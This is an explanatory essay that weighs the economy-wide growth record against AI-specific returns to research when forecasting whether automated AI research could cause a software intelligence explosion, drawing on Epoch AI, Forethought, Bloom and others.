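# Is economy-wide R&amp;D the right reference class for AI research that improves AI?

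## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

AI companies now use their own models to do part of the research that produces the next models. Economists and forecasters disagree about how much difference this will make. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, argues from the record of economic growth. It estimates that formal research and development (R&D), the research counted in official spending and employment figures, accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. It infers that automating ordinary work will matter more than automating research, including AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson take the other side in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that AI research is unusual because its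 product can do the next round of research, and that this loop could produce a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software on fixed hardware compresses years of progress into months.

Nobody has yet seen AI research run without people, so both sides have to predict how it would go by comparing it with something else. Much of their disagreement is about what to compare it with.

### Reference classes

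A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned the value of reference classes. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. When he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared, Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years, and no school ever used the book.

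Kahneman calls the team's own estimate the inside view and the estimate from other teams the outside view. He and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. The reference class supplies a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever else they know. For example, if you know only that a woman lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learned that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you would raise your guess. Kahneman says the method works only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

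That condition is hard to meet, because any case belongs to many classes with different records. For example, someone estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash can count crashes among all aircraft, aircraft of that make, or aircraft that one airline has flown in the past ten years, and will get three different answers. Each answer is correct for its class, but the frequencies alone don't show which class to use when a single number is needed. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

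People forecasting AI have long disagreed about which reference class to use. The economist Robin Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, disputed a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that no past situation resembles the arrival of AI closely enough to permit an outside view. Hanson replied that cases can be much less similar and still be useful comparisons, and he suggested looking at past predictions of events supposedly unlike anything before them. Yudkowsky later wrote, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, that this sort of exchange turns into "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of zero, while Hanson preferred a different class and so made a different prediction.

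In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people now use "outside view" to mean almost anything. By his rough guess, only about a fifth of its uses involve a reference class. The rest are analogies, trend lines, deference to experts, or a feeling that an idea is too strange to be true. He says reference class forecasting needs a larger sample and a closer similarity than an analogy does. By that standard, the record of economy-wide R&D falls between the two, because the sample is large but its similarity to AI research is open to dispute.

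At least four classes are on offer.

- All R&D in the economy. Statisticians have decades of figures for it, for whole countries. It takes in drug trials, car design and much else, and little of what it produces can do research.
- R&D in one industry, such as chips. Here an economist can match effort to results more closely. Chips also bear some resemblance to AI, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's.
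- Research on algorithms. The developers of the chess program Stockfish, for instance, improved it so often between 2013 and 2024 that it needs far less computation than it once did to play at a given strength. The product is software, as in AI, but the data series are few and short.
- Research whose product does research. This is the closest likeness and the emptiest class. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a loose definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would admit almost every technology in history. A strict one, a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, so far admits none.

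Reference classes more similar to AI research contain fewer cases, so a forecaster has to trade off similarity against the length of the historical record.

### What the growth record measures

Most of the evidence about R&D in the economy at large comes from growth accounting, a way of dividing a country's economic growth among its sources. Economists weight the growth of labour and capital by their shares of national income and subtract the total from the growth of output. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). In the United States, labour's weight is around 0.6 and capital's around 0.4. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, hours worked by 1 per cent, and the stock of machines and buildings by 4 per cent. Labour then accounts for 0.6 points of the growth in output, capital for 1.6, and TFP for the remaining 0.8.

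TFP is thus a remainder that includes better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods as well as invention, so economists need further estimates to work out how much of it R&D produced. It also includes the errors in every figure used in the subtraction. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of China, where one estimate puts TFP growth at 3.6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004 and another puts it near zero, because the two use different series for real output. American estimates are much less disputed, but they still depend on how the economist counts education or the misallocation of resources.

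### What AI researchers do

One of the two broad sources of AI progress is hardware. Developers train models with more compute (computing hardware and the calculations it performs) by spending more or buying better chips. Forethought gives the example of GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

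The other source is software, which here means everything except the hardware: the model's architecture, the training method, how the data is chosen and cleaned, fine-tuning, and the programs that let a model use tools. AI research in the narrow sense is the work of improving this software. Researchers pick a question, design an experiment, write the code, train or adjust a model to test the idea, study the result and decide what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues list three inputs to this work: human labour, experimental compute (computation used to test ideas) and inference compute (computation used to run trained models, including models that do research). They cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

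Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training computation needed to match GPT-2's score at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers can seldom measure efficiency this directly for newer abilities, so they usually take the rise in a model's capabilities, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. TFP is calculated by the same kind of subtraction, and in both cases the contribution of any input the analyst leaves out is counted as progress.

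### The equation for producing ideas

One equation serves for all four classes. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe TFP, and others have since applied it to computing hardware, farming, medicine and software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

*A* is the level of the technology, which is TFP for a whole economy and algorithmic efficiency for AI. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* is rising. *E* is research effort at a given time, usually measured as the number of researchers or as spending adjusted for wages. Some versions, including the one Erdil and colleagues use, add a constant that only sets the units.

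The exponent λ (lambda) determines how progress scales with the number of people working at once. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice the progress. Economists generally expect λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) determines how the growth rate changes as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, A^(−β) E^λ. If β is 0, a constant research staff keeps the technology growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely. If β is positive, the same staff achieves a smaller percentage gain each year because the easier ideas were found first.

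If effort and technology both grow steadily, the growth rate of *A* can stay constant only if the effects of β and λ cancel, so that β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*. The growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort is then λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*, or how many times the technology's level doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In a field where effort grows by 6 per cent a year and the technology by 3 per cent, *r* is 0.5, and researchers must double their cumulative effort twice to double the technology once. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort once quadruples the technology's level. Takeoff forecasters, who model how fast AI would improve once AI does AI research, care above all about whether *r* exceeds 1, because in the simplest models AI progress speeds itself up above that threshold.

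A small contribution to growth does not prove that *r* is low, because progress is *r* multiplied by the growth of effort. R&D may have added little because *r* is low or because effort grew slowly, and only a low *r* is a reason to expect less from automated research.

Estimating *r* also raises a reference class problem, because it requires deciding whose effort to count. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues observe, one could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group tends to grow much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower *r* for the same chess results. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors faced a similar problem in their 2020 study, the standard source on the economy's returns to research. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but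 electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower it, and they did not know how to build a research series that covered them all.

### When one input runs short

The equation treats all effort as a single quantity. Real research combines several inputs, and the effect of automating one depends on how easily it can replace the others. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution.

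In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps a good deal because one can knead while the other minds the bread, but a tenth mostly waits for the oven. If the elasticity of substitution between bakers and ovens is above 1, enough bakers can make up for any shortage of ovens, perhaps by baking over open fires. If it is exactly 1, each extra baker adds less than the last, but output can still grow without limit. If it is below 1, the single oven caps output however many bakers the owner hires.

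The height of the cap depends heavily on how far the elasticity is below 1. In the formula economists normally use, if bakers and ovens start with equal weight, unlimited bakers with one oven can produce at most twice the original output at an elasticity of 0.5, about five times at 0.7, and about five hundred times at 0.9. For AI research, the bakers are researchers, human or artificial, and the oven is the stock of chips on which they run experiments. Noise in most economic data could easily hide the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but here that difference would separate a brief spurt of progress from a very long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI companies as inconclusive.

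### Value and speed

Arguments about automated research often merge the question of where AI's economic value will come from with the question of how fast AI itself will improve. Epoch AI treats them separately. It uses growth figures to argue about economic value, while its doubts about runaway AI progress rest mainly on the need for experiments.

Epoch AI's claims about value are compatible with very fast AI progress, because AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce and could speed up enormously before the change showed up in national output. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in one of their models by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities need to improve for the research loop to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term,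 concentrated in work that a machine can easily check, such as software and mathematics. Conversely, AI could take over much office work and add hugely to output without new AI models arriving any faster.

The two questions are connected through money. A company that earns more from AI can buy more chips and use them to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop through the wider economy to be slower than the one inside the laboratory.

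### Where the classes might differ

Whether AI research will behave like the rest of R&D depends on four quantities, and a reference class that resembles AI research on one may be a poor guide to another. Returns to research effort, the *r* of the equation, are the most studied. Another is the need for experiments. A drug researcher must wait for patients to respond, while a chess programmer can test a change by letting the program play itself overnight. An AI researcher's wait is closer to the chess programmer's, but keeping it short requires more chips.

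Tasks that resist automation matter too. If AI does nine-tenths of a researcher's job and people must still do the rest, the remaining tenth can limit progress as the oven does, and how much it does so again depends on the elasticity of substitution. The last quantity is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use. Cunningham and colleagues stress that a company able to automate its research may still employ people to do it, because habits change slowly or regulators object. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it trusts the model enough, whereas a hospital or bank must first buy it, fit it into old systems and satisfy a regulator.

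## The case for judging AI research by the economy's record

In their 2025 Epoch AI essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against the view, which they had found among the heads of AI companies, that AI will matter mainly because it will do research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had named research in biology, neuroscience and economics as three of the five ways AI could benefit humanity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had talked about AI curing all diseases. Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI might spread through the whole economy as the transistor did, but he expected its effect on science to surpass everything else.

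Erdil and Barnett expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work, and they think the economy could then grow at least ten times faster than it does today. They also accept that a technology that could do all R&D but nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They deny only that research would be the most valuable use of AI.

### Where the 20 per cent comes from

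Erdil and Barnett measure the value of R&D by how much it has raised labour productivity, or output per hour of work. According to the official statistics they use, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.8 per cent. Privately funded research supplied about 0.2 percentage points of that TFP growth. For public research they rely on *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which attributes about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points, to government research. R&D as a whole then contributes 0.4 points a year, which is half of TFP growth and about 21 per cent of labour productivity growth (0.4 divided by 1.9).

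About half of labour productivity growth came from capital deepening, in which firms gave each worker more or better equipment. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to sources of total factor productivity other than R&D, such as better management.

Newer data barely change the result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now reports, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), that labour productivity grew by 2.0 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024 and TFP by 0.9 per cent. Private R&D again contributed 0.2 points of the labour productivity growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens have lowered their estimate of government R&D's share of TFP growth from about a quarter, in an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, to a fifth in the December 2025 version, or about 0.19 points a year since 1990. Private and government R&D together now account for 0.39 of the 2.0 points, which is still about 20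 per cent.

Deciding what to count as the contribution of R&D is harder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives the example of a drug company that develops a new treatment, which a competitor then studies and improves on. The Bureau's 0.2 points cover only spillovers of this kind, from one firm's research to other firms. The accounts treat firms' returns on their own research separately, as a return on capital, which comes to about 0.1 points a year. The Bureau's *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* advises users to include both when they want the total effect. Including both raises the R&D share to about a quarter.

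The Bureau's own *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* (2018) credits public R&D with only 0.05 points a year between 1987 and 2016, about a quarter of what Fieldhouse and Mertens find. The Bureau's statisticians assumed a return of 10 per cent on public research because so much of it has no commercial aim, and they had essentially one study to guide them.

| What counts as the contribution of R&D | Points a year, out of total growth | Share of labour productivity growth |
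|---|---|---|
| The essay's figures | 0.4 of 1.9 | 21% |
| The same items, newer figures | 0.39 of 2.0 | 20% |
| Newer figures plus firms' earnings from their own research | 0.49 of 2.0 | 25% |
| Newer private figure plus the Bureau's public estimate | 0.25 of 2.0 | 13% |

All these shares are rough, because the Bureau rounds its figures to one decimal place and its public estimate covers a wider economy than the others. But the essay's estimate of one fifth is well within their range.

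The treatment of capital makes a bigger difference. As the Bureau explains in its 2012 note, growth accountants credit each gain to its immediate cause, so if research makes a better machine possible, they credit the whole gain to the firm's investment in the machine. In standard growth theory, though, capital per worker would eventually stop rising if technology stopped improving. An economist who takes that view would compare R&D with TFP growth alone. On the essay's figures, R&D's contribution of 0.4 points would then be half of growth instead of a fifth.

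### Why ordinary work would add more

Erdil and Barnett check their estimate against US investment. If capital deepening supplies 50 per cent of productivity growth and private R&D 10 per cent, one might expect five times as much spending on capital as on R&D. Epoch AI puts actual spending at about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on R&D. The check assumes that returns diminish equally fast for both, and that nobody can easily invest in the other sources of TFP.

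The two ratios match less closely than they appear to. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the federal agency that surveys research spending, covers both public and private R&D. It puts the 2024 total at about $993 billion, with businesses funding about three-quarters. That makes private R&D nearer $740 billion, and the ratio nearer seven than five. The two ratios also measure different things. A firm sets its research budget by what it expects to earn, while the 10 per cent counts only gains that went to other firms.

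Erdil and Barnett's stronger argument uses the output elasticity of labour, which is the percentage by which output rises when the amount of labour rises by 1 per cent. In the American economy it is about 0.6. They think this is probably about five times the elasticity for R&D, which would then be about 0.12. At those values, doubling all labour would raise output by about 52 per cent, and doubling all R&D would raise it by about 9 per cent. They add that Americans spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D, and their rule of thumb is to automate the work on which the most money is spent.

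They also expect broad automation to reinforce itself. Doubling both labour and capital roughly doubles output. People can turn extra output into more machines but not into more workers, so the supply of workers has held growth back. If AI did the work, extra output could buy more labour as well as more machines. Any improvement in productivity, for example through learning by doing, would then accelerate growth. They see formal R&D as only one of several contributors.

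Companies also have reason to put AI into ordinary work because rivals and customers receive much of the benefit of any research a firm pays for. Erdil and Barnett conclude that most AI systems will earn their revenue outside R&D, and they advise AI companies to build agents that can browse the internet and run office software before models that assist biologists. They also think AI will not be able to do a researcher's whole job until it can do most other jobs, because research involves much more than abstract reasoning. They therefore predict a "general automation explosion", meaning several years or decades of visible, disruptive automation across many industries before AI transforms science.

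### Growth shares and rates of return

R&D's small share of past growth need not mean low returns, because the share also depends on how much is spent. Each year the Bureau's statisticians multiply the increase in the stock of private R&D by an assumed return of 30 per cent, then divide by the previous year's output. In 2002 the stock grew by $103 billion at 2009 prices, and they credited private R&D with 0.23 points of economy-wide growth. In 2012 the stock grew by only $27 billion, and the credit fell to 0.05 points, although the assumed return was the same. Because the statisticians fixed the return beforehand, the 0.2 points in the essay's sum are not evidence that research has low returns. They based the 30 per cent on many studies of firms, industries and single projects, and it is several times the average return on capital, which Fieldhouse and Mertens put at about 7 per cent.

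Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the return on government R&D, instead of assuming one, from the major changes since the Second World War in the research budgets that Congress voted for five federal agencies. They isolated the changes that were not reactions to the state of the economy and tracked productivity over the next 15 years. After an increase in non-defence research, total factor productivity (TFP) rose slowly, with the clearest effect 8 to 15 years later. Part of the rise came from roads, schools and other public works built in the same years. With that part subtracted, a 1 per cent increase in the stock of government R&D raises TFP by about 0.11 per cent. Since that stock averages only about 6 per cent of GDP, the return on each dollar is between 140 and 210 per cent a year. They found no clear effect from defence research, and their estimate for non-defence research is less certain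 when the years of the space race are excluded.

The Congressional Budget Office puts the return on public infrastructure at 12.4 per cent, less than a tenth of the estimated return on government R&D. But in Fieldhouse and Mertens's main calculation, government R&D and infrastructure each added 0.19 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1990 and 2009. Their shares of growth were equal despite the difference in returns because the government owned far more infrastructure.

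In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculate the return on R&D as the growth it causes divided by the share of GDP spent on it. American income per person has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year, and R&D spending has been about 2.7 per cent of GDP. If R&D caused all the growth, its return would be 67 per cent a year. With future benefits discounted at 5 per cent a year, each dollar spent would then yield about $13 in benefits.

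R&D does not cause all growth, so they correct for delays, the cost of equipment that puts new ideas to use, and improvements that workers find on the job. Their conservative estimate is still a return of about $5 for each dollar spent on R&D. If R&D supplies only one-fifth of growth, the essay's figure, their simplest formula still gives a return of about $2.70 per dollar, before any allowance for delay.

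### The defenders' answer

Erdil and Barnett anticipated part of this objection. They grant that the data might understate R&D's effect on growth, and that firms might spend little on R&D because others reap the benefits or because researchers duplicate one another's work. They find these explanations plausible but too weak to overturn their conclusion, since TFP varies between countries and periods for many reasons besides research.

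Bloom and his co-authors attributed all TFP growth to research. Erdil and Barnett think nothing supports that assumption, which favours their opponents, but they grant it for the sake of argument. Even then, the estimates imply that a 1 per cent increase in R&D spending raises output by only about 0.3 per cent, which is about the same as the effect of a 1 per cent increase in capital and half the effect of a 1 per cent increase in labour.

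This is a better argument than the one based on the 20 per cent figure. An elasticity compares growth in output with growth in effort, so a low level of past spending cannot push it down. The 0.3 is the economy's *r*, because output rises in step with TFP when labour and capital are held fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the value from Bloom and his co-authors as 0.32 and recalculates it as about 0.25.

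Barnett relied on elasticities again when readers of the Epoch AI essay asked how curing disease could be worth less than automating offices. He said his claim was that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour in general, not that technological progress is unimportant. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the many people who put inventions to use, and broad automation would supply more of all of these.

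The comparison assumes, however, that AI workers are plentiful. Elasticities compare equal percentage increases, and it takes about 20 times as many workers to expand the whole labour force by a given percentage as to expand the research workforce by the same percentage. Suppose a country has just enough AI workers to double its research labour. Spread across the whole economy, they would add about 5 per cent to total labour and raise output by about 3 per cent. In research they would raise output by about 23 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, or 9 per cent at 0.12. The real gain from research would be smaller, because the new researchers would also need equipment. It would take years to arrive, and the firms employing them would keep only part of it. Even so, on the essay's own figures, the first AI workers could easily add more to output in research than in ordinary jobs.

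The ranking reverses when AI becomes abundant. Ten times as much labour of every kind would multiply output by about four, compared with about two for ten times as much R&D. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is therefore sound for an economy in which AI can do nearly everything cheaply. It is weaker for the early period, when computing power is scarce and AI companies must choose where to use it.

### From the economy to AI research

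Erdil and Barnett argue that most growth does not come from R&D, and they ask for "a compelling reason" to think AI will reverse this pattern. The obvious candidate is the loop that Forethought describes, in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett call the runaway version of this loop a software-only singularity.

They concede that a software-only singularity might be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input to software research. This concession rests on Epoch AI's earlier work on chess programs and four other kinds of software, which found returns to research effort close to or above the threshold for runaway progress. That work assumed that researchers could make progress by thought alone.

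Erdil and Barnett think that assumption is probably wrong, because researchers also need experiments. They expect any acceleration to last only until chips run short, when people or machines would have to do the physical work of making more. They have no good estimate of how easily research labour can substitute for experiments, so they turn to the rest of the economy. One study, for example, put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. They estimate that, with that elasticity, a software-only singularity would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold.

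Erdil and Barnett also point out that people have been automating research for a long time. Programmers wrote libraries of reusable code, engineers built labour-saving laboratory equipment, and more recently language models began to write programs. The gains were modest. Erdil and Barnett admit that all this evidence is of low quality and that AI research might be an unusual case. They still conclude that a software-only singularity should be considered unlikely by default, which puts the burden of proof on those who expect one.

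Whether the burden belongs there depends on which past cases a forecaster starts from, and Erdil and Barnett use two sets. They judge the returns to research effort by the record of software, where their estimates are several times higher than the economy's 0.32. They use the record of the whole economy only to judge how badly a shortage of experiments would hold researchers back. A forecaster who starts from software would begin near even odds and then adjust downwards for the need for chips, while one who starts from the economy would begin much lower. The 20 per cent figure does not help to choose between these starting points, because it concerns neither the returns to software research nor the need for experiments.

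The history of partial automation is weaker evidence about full automation than it seems. In every earlier case people still did the rest of the work, and Erdil and Barnett infer from the record that these remaining tasks held research back. If so, there could be a sudden gain once AI takes over the last slow tasks, and a forecaster who expects an explosion from full automation would also have expected modest results so far. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that this history does not directly show how far research depends on experiments.

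The coding tools Erdil and Barnett had in mind were also new. A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that these tools had only recently become good and that many organisations had yet to adopt them. If so, they were looking for AI's effects on research before most researchers could have felt them.

The reply mostly disputes what they conclude from their economics rather than the economics itself. Its author agrees that broad automation might add more to growth, but expects companies to automate AI research early because AI researchers earn high salaries, regulators largely leave their work alone, and AI companies already understand the job. The author also thinks that automating research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons would add more to a country's power than automating ordinary work, so competing governments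 might push for it first. Such a government would want to know how soon it could have better AI than its rivals, which cannot be worked out from the output elasticities of labour and R&D.

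## The reply that AI research adds to its own workforce

Erdil and Barnett asked for a compelling reason to expect AI research to depart from the pattern of other R&D. Their opponents usually answer that most research leaves the supply of researchers unchanged. A new drug or strain of wheat, for example, doesn't produce more chemists or agronomists. But a model that can do AI research is itself an AI researcher, so improving it also enlarges the workforce that will make the next improvements.

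### Good's argument and the gap in it

Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made this argument in 1965. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything else. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

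His conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. A machine that can design a better successor may need far longer to do so than its own designers needed, and the successor may be only slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues dispute the word "unquestionably" for this reason. In their models, progress can slow down even when AI does all of the research, because ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

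Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the gap as a question about rates of return, asking how large an AI's next gain in ability would be if it used its previous gains to improve itself. In his example, human engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe these figures, since physical limits would intervene, but he still thought they contained a hint, because the historical trend in chips reflects how fast engineers with unchanging brains could solve a series of problems, and faster engineers should solve them sooner.

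This is also an argument against relying on the growth record. Yudkowsky compared it to a 1976 criticism by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to fall when inflation rose. When the Federal Reserve tried to use this pattern to push unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the pattern changed. Yudkowsky argued that the pattern in the growth record likewise need not hold for researchers who can improve their own minds, because people with essentially the same brains made all the technological progress in that record.

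In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson objected that it is far too easy to invent new theories, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Later writers have partly met this objection by using the equation for producing ideas, which economists had already fitted to other technologies, instead of inventing a theory of machine intelligence.

### How the loop would work

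In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson start from an AI system that can do every task a remote employee of an AI company could do. They hold the stock of chips fixed to see what better software could achieve alone.

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The company sets some of these copies to work on AI research. If they find a way to run the model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If they find a more efficient way to train, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips. In both cases, the company has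 more research labour for the next round.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two steps and emphasises how quickly the second follows the first. A company can use improved AI software in its research almost immediately, although a model trained from scratch may take three months or more. Better chips typically have to wait years for factories. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it develops their argument and is not an independent check on it.

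More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining improvements also get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling needs.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
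|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Progress slows if the number of papers needed for the next doubling more than doubles, and speeds up if it grows by less. In the example where it grows by a factor of 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that efficiency would be infinite after eight months. The returns to research effort, *r*, are about 0.6 in the first example and 1.7 in the second. If *r* were exactly 1, the number of papers needed would also double, and every doubling would take two months.

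Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson give an example where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet the software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. So even someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen has reason to expect a burst of progress when AI takes over the research.

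### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues derive the threshold from the equation for producing ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research labour. With a fixed human staff and a positive β, growth in *A* slows. Once AI does all the research, though, *E* depends on *A*. Chan and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion, so that E = kA for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

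dA/dt = A^(1−β) (kA)^λ = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and every improvement in the software raises the growth rate. Growth is steady if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. Since *r* is λ divided by β, growth speeds up only when *r* is above 1.

The assumption that labour grows in proportion to software quality is safest for improvements that make a model cheaper to run. Halving the computation each AI researcher needs doubles the number that can run on the same hardware. Improvements in training make the researchers more capable instead of more numerous, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to treat the two as equivalent. The existing estimates of *r* for AI measure training efficiency, where the assumption is weaker.

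The error could go in either direction. A somewhat better model might add little to research that depends on judgment it still lacks. But Chan and colleagues also point out that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability matter more than they do in the equation. Yudkowsky held a stronger version of this view. He said that chimpanzees have about a quarter of the human brain's volume, and that no number of them could match one person's intellectual output. He expected better minds to matter more than faster or larger ones, and all of these to matter more than extra copies.

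### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. The exponent λ − β is then 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For two of the three subfields, the range of plausible values for *r* extends below 1.

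They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace of software progress. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. For growth to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

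The sum also exposes a weakness of the model. If the doublings continue to shorten at the same rate, infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months, so the model goes from a tenfold speed-up to infinite progress in roughly two months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

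The 17-month figure depends on more than *r*. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, whereas economists generally expect less than twice as much. A forecaster can therefore accept that *r* is above 1 and still expect a much slower acceleration than in the example. Chan and colleagues also leave out any shortage of compute or data, so the calculation shows only what would happen if extra labour were enough.

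### Counting the new workforce

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many automated researchers an AI company could run. They divide the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) the company's chips can generate in a day by the number a model generates while doing one researcher's daily work. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers.

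Chan and colleagues allow that the tokens needed for a day's work could be about ten times more or fewer than estimated, which gives a range equivalent to 2 million to 200 million workers. Even the low end is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, though a company with paying customers could not spare most of it. Eth and Davidson raise a harder problem, which is that the first AI systems to match human experts might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one. In that case, 10 million copies would accomplish only as much as a few thousand people.

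How long this would matter depends on how fast the cost falls. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of running models doubles about every six months, and at that pace a thousandfold improvement would take five years. Chan and colleagues cite data that suggest a shorter wait, with the price of running a model at a given level of ability falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy a hundred times as many AI researchers in eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But part of the fall in price came from cheaper chips and would not continue on fixed hardware.

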